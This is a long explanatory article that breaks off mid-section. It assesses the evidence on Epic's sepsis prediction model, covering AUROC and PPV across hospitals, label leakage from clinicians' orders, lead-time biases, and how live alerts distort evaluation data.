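The 2021 Michigan evaluation of version 1, which led to the dispute over billing codes, covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 6.6% involved sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists its results per hospital stay as an AUROC of 0.63 and, at an alert threshold of 6, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

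At a PPV of 12%, clinicians would assess about eight flagged stays to find one with sepsis. If they instead reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold. A higher threshold would probably have raised the PPV, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was only 33%, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

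### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters. They set the threshold separately at each health system, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis stays at each one. This makes the other figures easier to compare.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
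| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| **Encounter-level** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Prediction-level, 4-hour horizon** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| **Prediction-level, 12-hour horizon** | | | | |
| Number needed to evaluate | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

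Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with an encounter-level AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. This comparison is much stronger than one between separate studies because it used the same patients and the same definition of sepsis for both versions.

The prediction-level sensitivities are well below 60% because a flagged patient's score is above the threshold only part of the time. At Michigan, only a quarter of the scores from the four hours before sepsis were high enough to trigger an alert. The number needed to evaluate here also counts scores rather than patients, so a single patient who stays above the threshold for 17 hours without developing sepsis contributes 68 false positives.

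Lengthening the prediction horizon makes the model look better by one measure and worse by another. When Wong and colleagues extended it from four hours to the rest of the stay, Emory's number needed to evaluate fell from 24 to 7, because more of the patients with high scores developed sepsis within the longer period. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, because a patient who will develop sepsis next week doesn't yet look very different from one who never will.

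The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice about unreliable early scores, Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour with no blood count available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis stays at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as cases the model did not flag in advance lowers sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the model, since an alert could have given them less than an hour's warning, but less reasonable for a hospital that wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients the software will flag.

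### How the highest score can flatter a model

Encounter-level evaluation covers different periods for patients with and without sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues used the eight hours before time zero for patients with sepsis, which allows up to 32 scores. They used the whole stay for everyone else, but half of those stays, many of them emergency visits, lasted less than 4.7 hours, which allows at most about 19 scores. A patient with more scores is more likely to have a high one by chance. If a model produced random numbers, each with a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, it would flag 28% of patients with 32 scores and 17% of patients with 19, and so would appear to detect sepsis.

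The bias can also count against a model, since the random model would almost certainly flag a patient who stays for five days without sepsis. The overall effect depends on the mix of short and long stays. Tuttle and colleagues argue that it usually favours the model, partly because their encounter-level method also discards some false alarms. If a patient sets off alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method counts only the hours just before onset.

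*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction*, which presents a French model called SEPSI Score, acknowledges a similar problem. Its test used time windows at the onset of sepsis for cases and random windows for everyone else. The paper states that this arrangement favours the model.

The results from the four health systems fit this explanation. Encounter-level AUROC rose as the typical patient's number of scores fell, from 0.82 at Michigan, with 93 scores, to 0.92 at MetroHealth, with 11. Short stays cannot be the only reason, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC at the prediction level. Its patients with and without sepsis were probably also harder to tell apart.

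### Why two prediction-level results disagree

A hospital that saw Wong and colleagues' prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 would view version 2 very differently from one that saw Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. The most useful comparison is with Dutta and colleagues' study at Mass General Brigham, because that team and the Tufts team both ran the model silently in Massachusetts hospitals in 2024 with an eight-hour horizon. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for Sepsis-3.

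Three differences could explain the gap:

- **Local training.** Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version, whereas the other two teams used versions tuned on local records.
- **The sepsis label.** Tuttle and colleagues describe their rule as Sepsis-3, but measured organ dysfunction with quick SOFA, a three-item bedside score, where the other teams used the full SOFA score.
- **The averaging.** Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and then averaged them according to how many patients were still present.

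Training and labelling should also affect the encounter-level results, but those are similar, at 0.86 for Tufts and 0.89 for Mass General Brigham. The gap appears only at the prediction level, so the averaging is the most likely main cause. The quick SOFA label may still have contributed, because it can shift time zero, and timing matters more over a short horizon.

Averaging by hour matters because both sepsis and high scores are concentrated early in the stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. About 14% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with only 2–3% of later scores. In an invented example, a useless model gives every patient a score of 15 at hour 3 and a score of 3 at hour 60. It scores 1,000 patients at each point, and 20 of those scored at hour 3 and one of those scored at hour 60 develop sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC is 0.5 within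 either hour, because everyone has the same score. Pooling all 2,000 scores raises the AUROC to 0.73, because nearly all the cases come from the hour when scores were high.

Wong and colleagues give one prediction-level AUROC per site and horizon, which suggests that they pooled the hours. Pooling is valid because sepsis is more likely soon after arrival. But emergency doctors already know that, and need help distinguishing between patients who arrived at about the same time. Tuttle and colleagues' method is closer to that task, but so few cases occur late in the stay that the AUROCs for those hours are unstable. Any of these teams could find out how much the averaging matters by applying both methods to its existing scores.

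### From accuracy to false alarms

Even the more favourable encounter-level figures imply many false alarms, as the Tufts results show. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, and 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Applied to 10,000 stays:

- 330 stays involve sepsis, and the model flags 62% of them, or about 205. It misses about 125.
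- 9,670 stays do not involve sepsis, and the model wrongly flags 12.4% of them, or about 1,200.
- Of about 1,405 flagged stays, 205 are correct, so the PPV is just under 15%.

Staff would therefore assess about six patients without sepsis for each one with it. False alarms outnumber correct ones because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to 1, and even a small error rate in the larger group produces many false alarms. Raising specificity to 95% would cut the false alarms to about 480 and double the PPV to 30%. Raising sensitivity to 100% at the original specificity would increase the PPV only to about 22%.

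A better AUROC also does not guarantee a better PPV. In Wong and colleagues' study, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but its PPV was only 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a PPV of 26%, and sepsis was more than three times as common there.

These calculations still count each stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The ratio staff would see depends on how the hospital silences repeat alerts.

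The overall figures also hide large differences between age groups. Among patients over 69 at Tufts, the encounter-level AUROC was 0.75, and the model flagged about a third of those who never had sepsis. This group accounted for more than half of all sepsis cases. Among patients under 34, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% but caught only 35% of cases. Part of the overall AUROC of 0.86 therefore comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, which staff could do without software.

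### Why results differ between hospitals

The widest comparison of hospitals, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023), examined version 1 at nine networked US hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters in total. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the team. All nine hospitals had the same model, so the differences must come from the patients, the care they received or the way staff recorded it.

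The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. At the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the two where 4.8% or less did, both were 0.72. But the AUROC did not fall steadily as the sepsis rate rose. It was 0.60 at a hospital with a rate of 6.5% and 0.70 at one with a rate of 8.2%.

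The AUROC falls in hospitals with more sepsis because patients without sepsis are usually sicker there too. Their abnormal pulse, blood pressure and blood results resemble those of sepsis, so they are harder to distinguish from the cases. This is consistent with the rule that the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, since that rule applies when only the number of cases changes.

The AUROC also varies between departments. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 had a prediction-level AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that monitors mainly ward patients should therefore give little weight to an AUROC based largely on emergency visits.

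Patel and colleagues combined the outside evaluations of version 1 and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Using a statistical test, Patel and colleagues attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to what any particular hospital would find. The evidence is also narrow, despite covering 922,754 encounters, because it all comes from the nine networked hospitals and two studies at the University of Michigan.

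Epic responded that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own data, and cited the validation at four health systems. Epic's point about first-generation models is accurate for sepsis, since all the pooled sepsis results concern version 1. Outside results have also matched Epic's figures more closely for version 2 than for version 1. The company reported encounter-level AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and outside teams have found 0.82 to 0.92.

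The model's performance still varies between hospitals after local tuning. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites had tuned version 2, but the PPV at one was twice that at another. Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, which a small hospital may need years to accumulate.

Results for Duke's Sepsis Watch varied less when researchers tried it elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four sites. This is good evidence that a model can work outside the academic centre that built it, but the sites all belonged to one health system, and Epic's model also performs best in emergency departments. The area under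 the precision-recall curve, roughly an average PPV, was 0.18 to 0.25, similar to the 0.24 that Dutta and colleagues found for Epic's version 2 under Sepsis-3. Sepsis Watch may be the better model, but establishing that would require testing both on the same patients.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

A PPV of 15% may be acceptable if the response is a two-minute check by a nurse, and unacceptable if it is a course of antibiotics. Decision curve analysis accounts for this judgement by using a threshold probability, the lowest risk of sepsis at which a clinician would consider the response worthwhile. This is different from the alert threshold, which is a score. A clinician who would assess up to 20 patients to find one case has a threshold probability of 5%, and so accepts up to 19 false alarms for each correct one.

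Researchers then calculate the net benefit, where *p* is the threshold probability and *N* the number of stays:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At a *p* of 5%, each false positive cancels one-nineteenth of a true positive. The table applies the formula to the Tufts example, which has 205 true positives and 1,199 false positives, and compares the model with assessing every patient. Results are per 10,000 stays. Assessing nobody always scores zero.

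| Threshold probability | Assess flagged patients | Assess everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 193 | 232 |
| 5% | 142 | −179 |
| 10% | 72 | −744 |
| 20% | −95 | −2,088 |

If an assessment is almost no burden, staff do best to assess everyone. At threshold probabilities of 5% and 10%, the model is better than assessing everyone or having no alerts. At 20% it is worse than having no alerts, because its net benefit is zero when the threshold probability equals the PPV and negative above that. A full decision curve repeats the calculation across many threshold probabilities, using a stricter alert threshold as the probability rises.

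Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for version 2 and found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms are given little weight. The positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. These results suggest that an alert could justify a quick check, but not a treatment that makes sense only when sepsis is more likely than not.

The method works best when scores correspond to actual risks, but Epic's do not, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. For Sepsis-3, they found that predicted and observed risk differed by about five percentage points on average, which is large when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis.

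Net benefit is calculated from the same counts of true and false positives as the PPV, and does not measure whether patients benefit. Every true positive adds the same amount to the total, so a flag on a patient who is already receiving antibiotics counts as much as a flag on a patient whom nobody had suspected of having sepsis. The thousandth false alarm also subtracts the same amount as the first, although staff may have stopped paying attention by then.

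## Whether the model is ahead of the clinicians

A sepsis alert tells staff something new only if they do not already suspect sepsis. Most accuracy figures cover the period up to time zero, and clinicians have often acted by then. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that in 84.8% of sepsis stays at the University of Michigan, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A model can therefore look accurate either because it predicts sepsis from changes in the patient or because it detects from the record that a clinician already suspects it.

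Software that identified the patients clinicians miss could help. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor who worked on the study, says in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis."

### How a clinician's suspicion reaches the score

A doctor who is worried about infection orders a lactate test, blood cultures or antibiotics, and the orders go into the record that the model uses. Many past patients with such orders turned out to have sepsis, so a model trained on their records gives a higher score once an order appears. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. Less obvious signs of concern, such as more frequent checks of vital signs or blood tests in the middle of the night, can have the same effect. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage.

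In this invented example, the evaluators use the SEP-1 criteria:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | A nurse records a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 108 |
| 09:00 | A doctor writes "possible pneumonia" and orders blood cultures and a lactate test |
| 10:00 | The orders push the score over the alert threshold |
| 11:00 | The patient receives an antibiotic |
| 14:00 | Blood pressure falls to 86/50, which completes the SEP-1 criteria (time zero) |

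Measured against time zero, the alert came four hours early. But it came an hour after the doctor had ordered cultures, so it told staff nothing new. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, split the apparent warning into two parts:

alert to time zero = (alert to recognition) + (recognition to time zero)

In this case, the doctor was five hours ahead of time zero and the model was an hour behind the doctor, so the model was four hours ahead of time zero (4 = −1 + 5).

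Clinicians may often be ready to treat sepsis hours before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward, so clinicians' lead in practice may be smaller. Even so, an alert three or four hours before Sepsis-3 onset may still come after clinicians would have chosen to treat.

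### Version 1 before treatment began

Kamran and colleagues tested version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis under a combination of the SEP-1 and CDC criteria. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis. They then calculated accuracy three times, each time using the highest score from a shorter part of the stay:

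| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is a poor measure of how well the model predicts sepsis, because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases before clinicians had acted.

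The result depended on which clinical order was used as the cut-off. When the team removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Using fluid orders instead reduced it only to 0.61, but fewer than a third of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came just after they had met the criteria.

Part of the fall comes from having less information. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To measure this effect, the team built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, so the difficulty of predicting earlier may explain more than half of the drop. The rest is consistent with Epic's model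 relying on orders. For a hospital, the cause matters less than the fact that neither model could identify sepsis before clinicians did.

These findings come from one medical centre and apply to the older model, not to the redesigned version 2.

### Simple scores and the same deadline

Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, compared version 1 with three simpler scores at five North Carolina hospitals. They set time zero at 15 minutes before the first order for cultures or antimicrobials, so these orders could not have raised the score. The study included 1,324 patients with sepsis under the ASE definition.

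| | Epic version 1 (score of 8 or more) | SIRS | Quick SOFA | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged by time zero | 19.7% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Sepsis cases flagged later | 65.5% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Sepsis cases never flagged | 14.8% | 4.8% | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| Median delay after time zero, among flagged cases | 68 minutes | 7 minutes | 74 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Patients without sepsis flagged during the stay | 27% | 58% | 31% | 57% |

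SIRS flagged more than twice as many cases in time as Epic's model, but it also flagged most patients who never had sepsis. A rule that flags most patients will inevitably catch many sepsis cases early. Four of the hospitals also had a live SIRS alert in the emergency department, which may have prompted some of the orders it appeared to precede.

Quick SOFA is a fairer comparison because its false-alarm rate was close to that of Epic's model. Using only three bedside observations, it flagged slightly more cases than Epic's model before clinicians acted. On this evidence, the extra complexity of version 1 of Epic's model did not produce earlier warnings.

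### Version 2 before the first order

The results for version 2 are better. Wong and colleagues first measured its accuracy at four health systems using predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. They then counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, if that came earlier.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
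| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over Sepsis-3 | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead over the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Version 1 did not maintain its performance when the team applied the earlier deadline to the same patients. The improvement therefore can't be due only to a more lenient definition of sepsis or to patients whose sepsis was easier to predict.

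The lead times were less consistent. At Oregon, moving the deadline cut the median lead time by two-thirds, and for a quarter of flagged patients the alert came essentially no earlier than the first order. The alerts were also live at all four sites, so clinicians may have placed some of those orders in response to them.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running version 2 in silent mode. When they kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, accuracy did not fall under Sepsis-3 or ASE. However, their Sepsis-3 time zero was already the first culture or antibiotic, so the new deadline could hardly have changed that result. SEP-1 is a better test because its time zero depends on vital signs and organ dysfunction, and under that definition the AUROC fell slightly.

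Using the first lactate order as the deadline made a much larger difference, reducing the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues still conclude that they found no significant degradation before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.14.

Yet the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly an average PPV, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This rise and the fall in AUROC could both occur if the new deadline left a sicker group of patients in the analysis, since more sepsis raises the PPV and sicker patients without sepsis lower the AUROC. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison in general. An earlier deadline changes the mix of patients and scores, so the fall in AUROC does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

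### Clinical judgement as a shortcut

Yang and colleagues set out a general argument about models that learn from hospital records. It has four premises:

1. Clinicians' actions carry information that the rest of the record may lack. A doctor may order a lactate test after noticing something that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity came close to the published accuracy of models that used full records.
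2. Training rewards accurate predictions regardless of where the information comes from. An order that improves the prediction is as useful to the model as a fall in blood pressure.
3. The usual checks for data leakage don't detect the problem. They look for information from the future, such as a discharge code in a prediction made on the first day. A lactate order that is already in the record passes the check.
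4. Before anyone suspects sepsis, the actions that express suspicion have not happened.

A model that is accurate with those actions in the record may therefore not be accurate without them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which doctors always recognise the disease correctly and place an order, and the model repeats the order. Its AUROC is 1 and its alerts can come long before time zero, but every alert comes after the doctor has acted.

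The last three premises are hard to dispute. The first is a matter of degree, and its importance varies between models. Yang and colleagues themselves cite the small fall for version 2 as a reason to test each model separately. Their argument puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model gives early warning, but it does not show that any particular model fails to.

A model that relies on clinicians' suspicion could also do harm when they have none. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe a possible "awareness deadlock", in which a clinician who does not suspect sepsis orders no tests, the model gives a low score because there are no abnormal results, and the low score reassures the clinician. They cite a published model whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999. If nobody had ordered a lactate test, the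 model received what Prasad and colleagues call an impossibly reassuring result.

One solution is to use only information that staff collect from nearly everyone. Prasad and colleagues built a model for emergency patients from age, sex and the vital signs taken on arrival. Its AUROC was 0.77 in held-out patients, and adding three yes-or-no questions and a history of major illness raised it to 0.83. The first version doesn't depend on clinical suspicion, but the team considered its accuracy moderate and expected frequent false alarms, missed cases or both.

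### What an order proves

Defenders of the models can reply that an order does not prove anyone has recognised sepsis. Many hospitals order lactate tests routinely, and a doctor may request one to rule sepsis out. In Prasad and colleagues' training data, 49% of patients without sepsis had a lactate test. The share is probably lower among ordinary emergency patients, because the team had added patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics. If evaluators treat every lactate order as recognition, they discard some scores that could have given staff new information.

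The opposite error can also occur when a doctor suspects sepsis for an hour before ordering anything, because a model that raises an alert during that hour will appear to be ahead of the doctor. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis using several different signs that clinicians have recognized sepsis.

The existing studies allow a rough version of that test, since an antibiotic order is stronger evidence of recognition than a lactate order. For version 1, Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, so the objection does not explain that version's poor performance. The objection is more persuasive for version 2. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 before the first antibiotic order, almost the same as before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In Dutta and colleagues' study, performance fell sharply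 only when the cutoff was the lactate order, the most ambiguous of the three orders.

A second reply is that a late alert can still speed up treatment. In the example above, the doctor ordered cultures at 09:00 but the patient received no antibiotic until 11:00. An alert at 10:00 might have prompted someone to give it sooner. This is plausible, especially since the first relevant order in 47% of Michigan's sepsis stays was a lactate test, so at least some of those stays had a gap between the first order and treatment.

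But that would make the alert a reminder to finish treatment, and evaluators would need to test it as one. They could start by counting how many flagged patients with sepsis had not yet received antibiotics when the alert appeared, which neither an AUROC nor a lead time over Sepsis-3 measures.

### Cases that lead times leave out

Lead times usually cover only the true positives, the sepsis cases that the model flagged in time. Suppose ten patients develop sepsis. The model flags six of them before clinicians act, by one, two, three, four, five and six hours. It flags two others after clinicians act and misses the remaining two. The median lead among the first six is 3.5 hours. If the other four count as zero, the median for all ten is 1.5 hours.

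Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the deadline, so their figures leave out late alerts. Even random alerts would have a positive median lead by this method. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) did include late alerts in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of version 1 in two Texas emergency departments. The median lead over Sepsis-3 was zero, and half of the 2,253 flagged sepsis cases had their alert after onset. Another 3,180 sepsis cases had no alert, so only about 21% of all cases had one before onset.

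Very early alerts can also inflate the median lead time. Wong and colleagues measured lead time from the first time a patient's score crossed the threshold. If a score crosses it after an operation on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, the alert counts as three days' warning, even if it had nothing to do with the later infection. At Oregon, a quarter of flagged patients had an alert more than 81 hours before they met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

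A more informative measure is the share of all sepsis cases that a model flags a useful time before the first order. At Michigan, version 2 flagged 60% of the cases analyzed, half of them at least 7.1 hours before the first order, so it flagged at most 30% of the analyzed cases that early. Including the first-hour cases that the team excluded lowers the share to about 21% of all sepsis cases.

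## How a live alert changes the data used to judge it

Once staff can see a sepsis model's alerts, they test and treat some patients because of them. Evaluators then judge the model against outcomes in those same patients' records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions, because they result from a prediction and change the outcome used to check it. This testing and treatment can make a model look worse or better than it is. It can also lower a hospital's death rate from sepsis without preventing any deaths.

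### Prevented cases and added labels

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis under ordinary care. Staff then start to act on the alerts, and early antibiotics stop 100 of the 300 from going into organ failure. Only 200 flagged patients now meet the definition of sepsis, so the measured positive predictive value (PPV) falls from 30% to 20%, although the model has not changed. If treatment prevented more cases, the measured PPV would fall further.

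Alerts can also add cases. Some of the other 700 flagged patients have organ dysfunction from another cause, such as dehydration that has raised their creatinine. If the alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, such a patient can meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, because those orders are used as evidence of infection. If this happens to 100 patients, the measured PPV rises.

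| What the alerts do | Cases among flagged patients | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 30% | 75% |
| Prevent 100 cases | 200 | 20% | 67% |
| Add 100 labels | 400 | 40% | 80% |
| Both | 300 | 30% | 75% |

In the last row, the alerts have changed the outcomes of 200 patients, but the accuracy figures are the same as if the alerts had had no effect. Stable accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence that the alerts have not affected the data.

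Ansari and colleagues simulated how much preventing deterioration could lower the measured performance of a published model that predicts it from hospital records. They took patients whom the model flagged but nobody had treated, and assumed that staff treated some of them and that some of those treatments worked. As both proportions approached 100%, the apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though the model's scores did not change. It fell below 0.5 because the remaining cases were mostly patients with low scores.

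Real sepsis alerts are unlikely to cause such a large fall. Treatment can prevent a case only if it begins before the organs fail, and many patients already have organ dysfunction when the alert appears. Treatment may save these patients' lives, but they still count as cases.

The labelling effect depends on how readily prompts change what staff order. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* describes the opposite case, in which a hospital network facing a shortage of blood culture bottles used staff education and an alert in the record to discourage unnecessary cultures. Over the next 90 days, 34% fewer patients had a culture than in the 90 days before, and 7% fewer received a diagnosis of sepsis. A computerised rule that requires a culture would probably be more sensitive to the drop in testing than these diagnoses were.

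An added label can be correct, because the alert may have led staff to find a real infection they would otherwise have missed. In that case, the higher PPV is the more accurate one. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, a review, reports that identified sepsis rose from 3.5% to 3.8% of at-risk patients after one early-warning system went live. The rise could reflect better detection, more precautionary treatment or both, and the totals can't show which.

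The alert can also create its own lead time. If an alert at 09:00 prompts a culture at 09:30, and the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria because of that culture, time zero is 09:30. The evaluation records half an hour of early warning, but that half hour is the time the nurse took to respond.

### How far version 2's results may be inflated

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts could have inflated version 2's accuracy in their study of four health systems. They suggest the problem was limited because sepsis incidence after the switch to version 2 did not differ significantly from historical rates, and because version 1 had already been triggering alerts in the same workflow.

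The incidence check does limit how large a net increase in labels is likely to have been. At Michigan, 1,345 stays counted as sepsis, and the model flagged about 807 of them. If 100 of those 807 had met the definition only because of an alert, removing their labels would lower the PPV from 13% to 11.4% and incidence from 4.1% to 3.8%. That difference in incidence might well be detectable in a study of more than 32,000 encounters.

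But the historical rates come from a period when version 1's alerts were live, so comparing against them cannot show how many labels alerts in general had added. The total can also stay the same while different patients receive the label. Suppose version 1's alerts had been adding 50 cases among the patients it flagged, and version 2's alerts then added 50 among the patients it flagged. Incidence would not change, but the extra labels would favour version 2 in a comparison of the two, because version 1 was by then running silently and could no longer prompt orders. If version 2's alerts prevented sepsis, that would bias the comparison against it.

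Labelling probably does not explain most of version 2's advantage. In the Mass General Brigham study, where staff could not see the scores, version 2's encounter-level AUROC under Sepsis-3 was well within the range Wong and colleagues found with live alerts.

### A lower death rate with the same number of deaths

Added sepsis labels can also lower the death rate among labeled patients without preventing any deaths. Suppose a hospital labels 100 patients as having sepsis and 15 of them die, a rate of 15%. After the alerts go live, staff also give the sepsis label to 25 mildly ill patients, one of whom dies. The rate is now 16 deaths among 125 patients, or 12.8%. The same patients would have died without the alerts, but one of the deaths would have been recorded under another diagnosis.

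The fall corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.85. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a risk ratio of 0.81. Any of those studies that counted deaths only in labelled patients could be biased by this effect.

Death rates can fall in this way without any software. Rhee and Klompas point out in *Sepsis trends* that awareness campaigns and screening also lead clinicians to diagnose sepsis in more patients. Studies that applied consistent clinical criteria to US records found that mortality was essentially stable over about a decade.

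National claims data from Japan show how misleading the death rate among patients labelled with sepsis can be. *Epidemiology and outcomes of septic shock in Japan* reports that between 2010 and 2020 the death rate among patients with sepsis but not shock fell from 26.0% to 18.0%, while deaths in this group rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 inpatients. These figures imply that labelled cases rose from about 27 to 46 per 1,000 inpatients. An ageing population may explain some of the additional deaths, and better care some of the lower rate, but the rate alone would suggest a much greater improvement than the two measures together.

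A hospital programme can change the mix of patients much faster. *A state-wide implementation of a whole of hospital sepsis pathway* evaluated a set of procedures for recognising and treating sepsis that did not include a machine-learning model. The death rate fell from 11.4% of 876 patients to 5.8% of 1,476. Meanwhile, the share with a confirmed bloodstream infection fell from 32% to 21%, and the share whose sepsis diagnosis doctors had ruled out by discharge rose from 0.9% to 6.7%. These mistaken diagnoses explain little of the fall in the death rate, because even if none of those patients died, excluding them leaves rates of 11.5% and 6.2%. Milder infections and better treatment could each explain more of it.

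### When a harmful model remains accurate

Just as successful treatment can make a model look worse, harmful treatment can make it look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions for this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

The paper's main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

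In a hypothetical example of the effect on accuracy, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 20 of the fast group survive. Twenty more patients die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

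The formal result rests on a deliberately simple setting:

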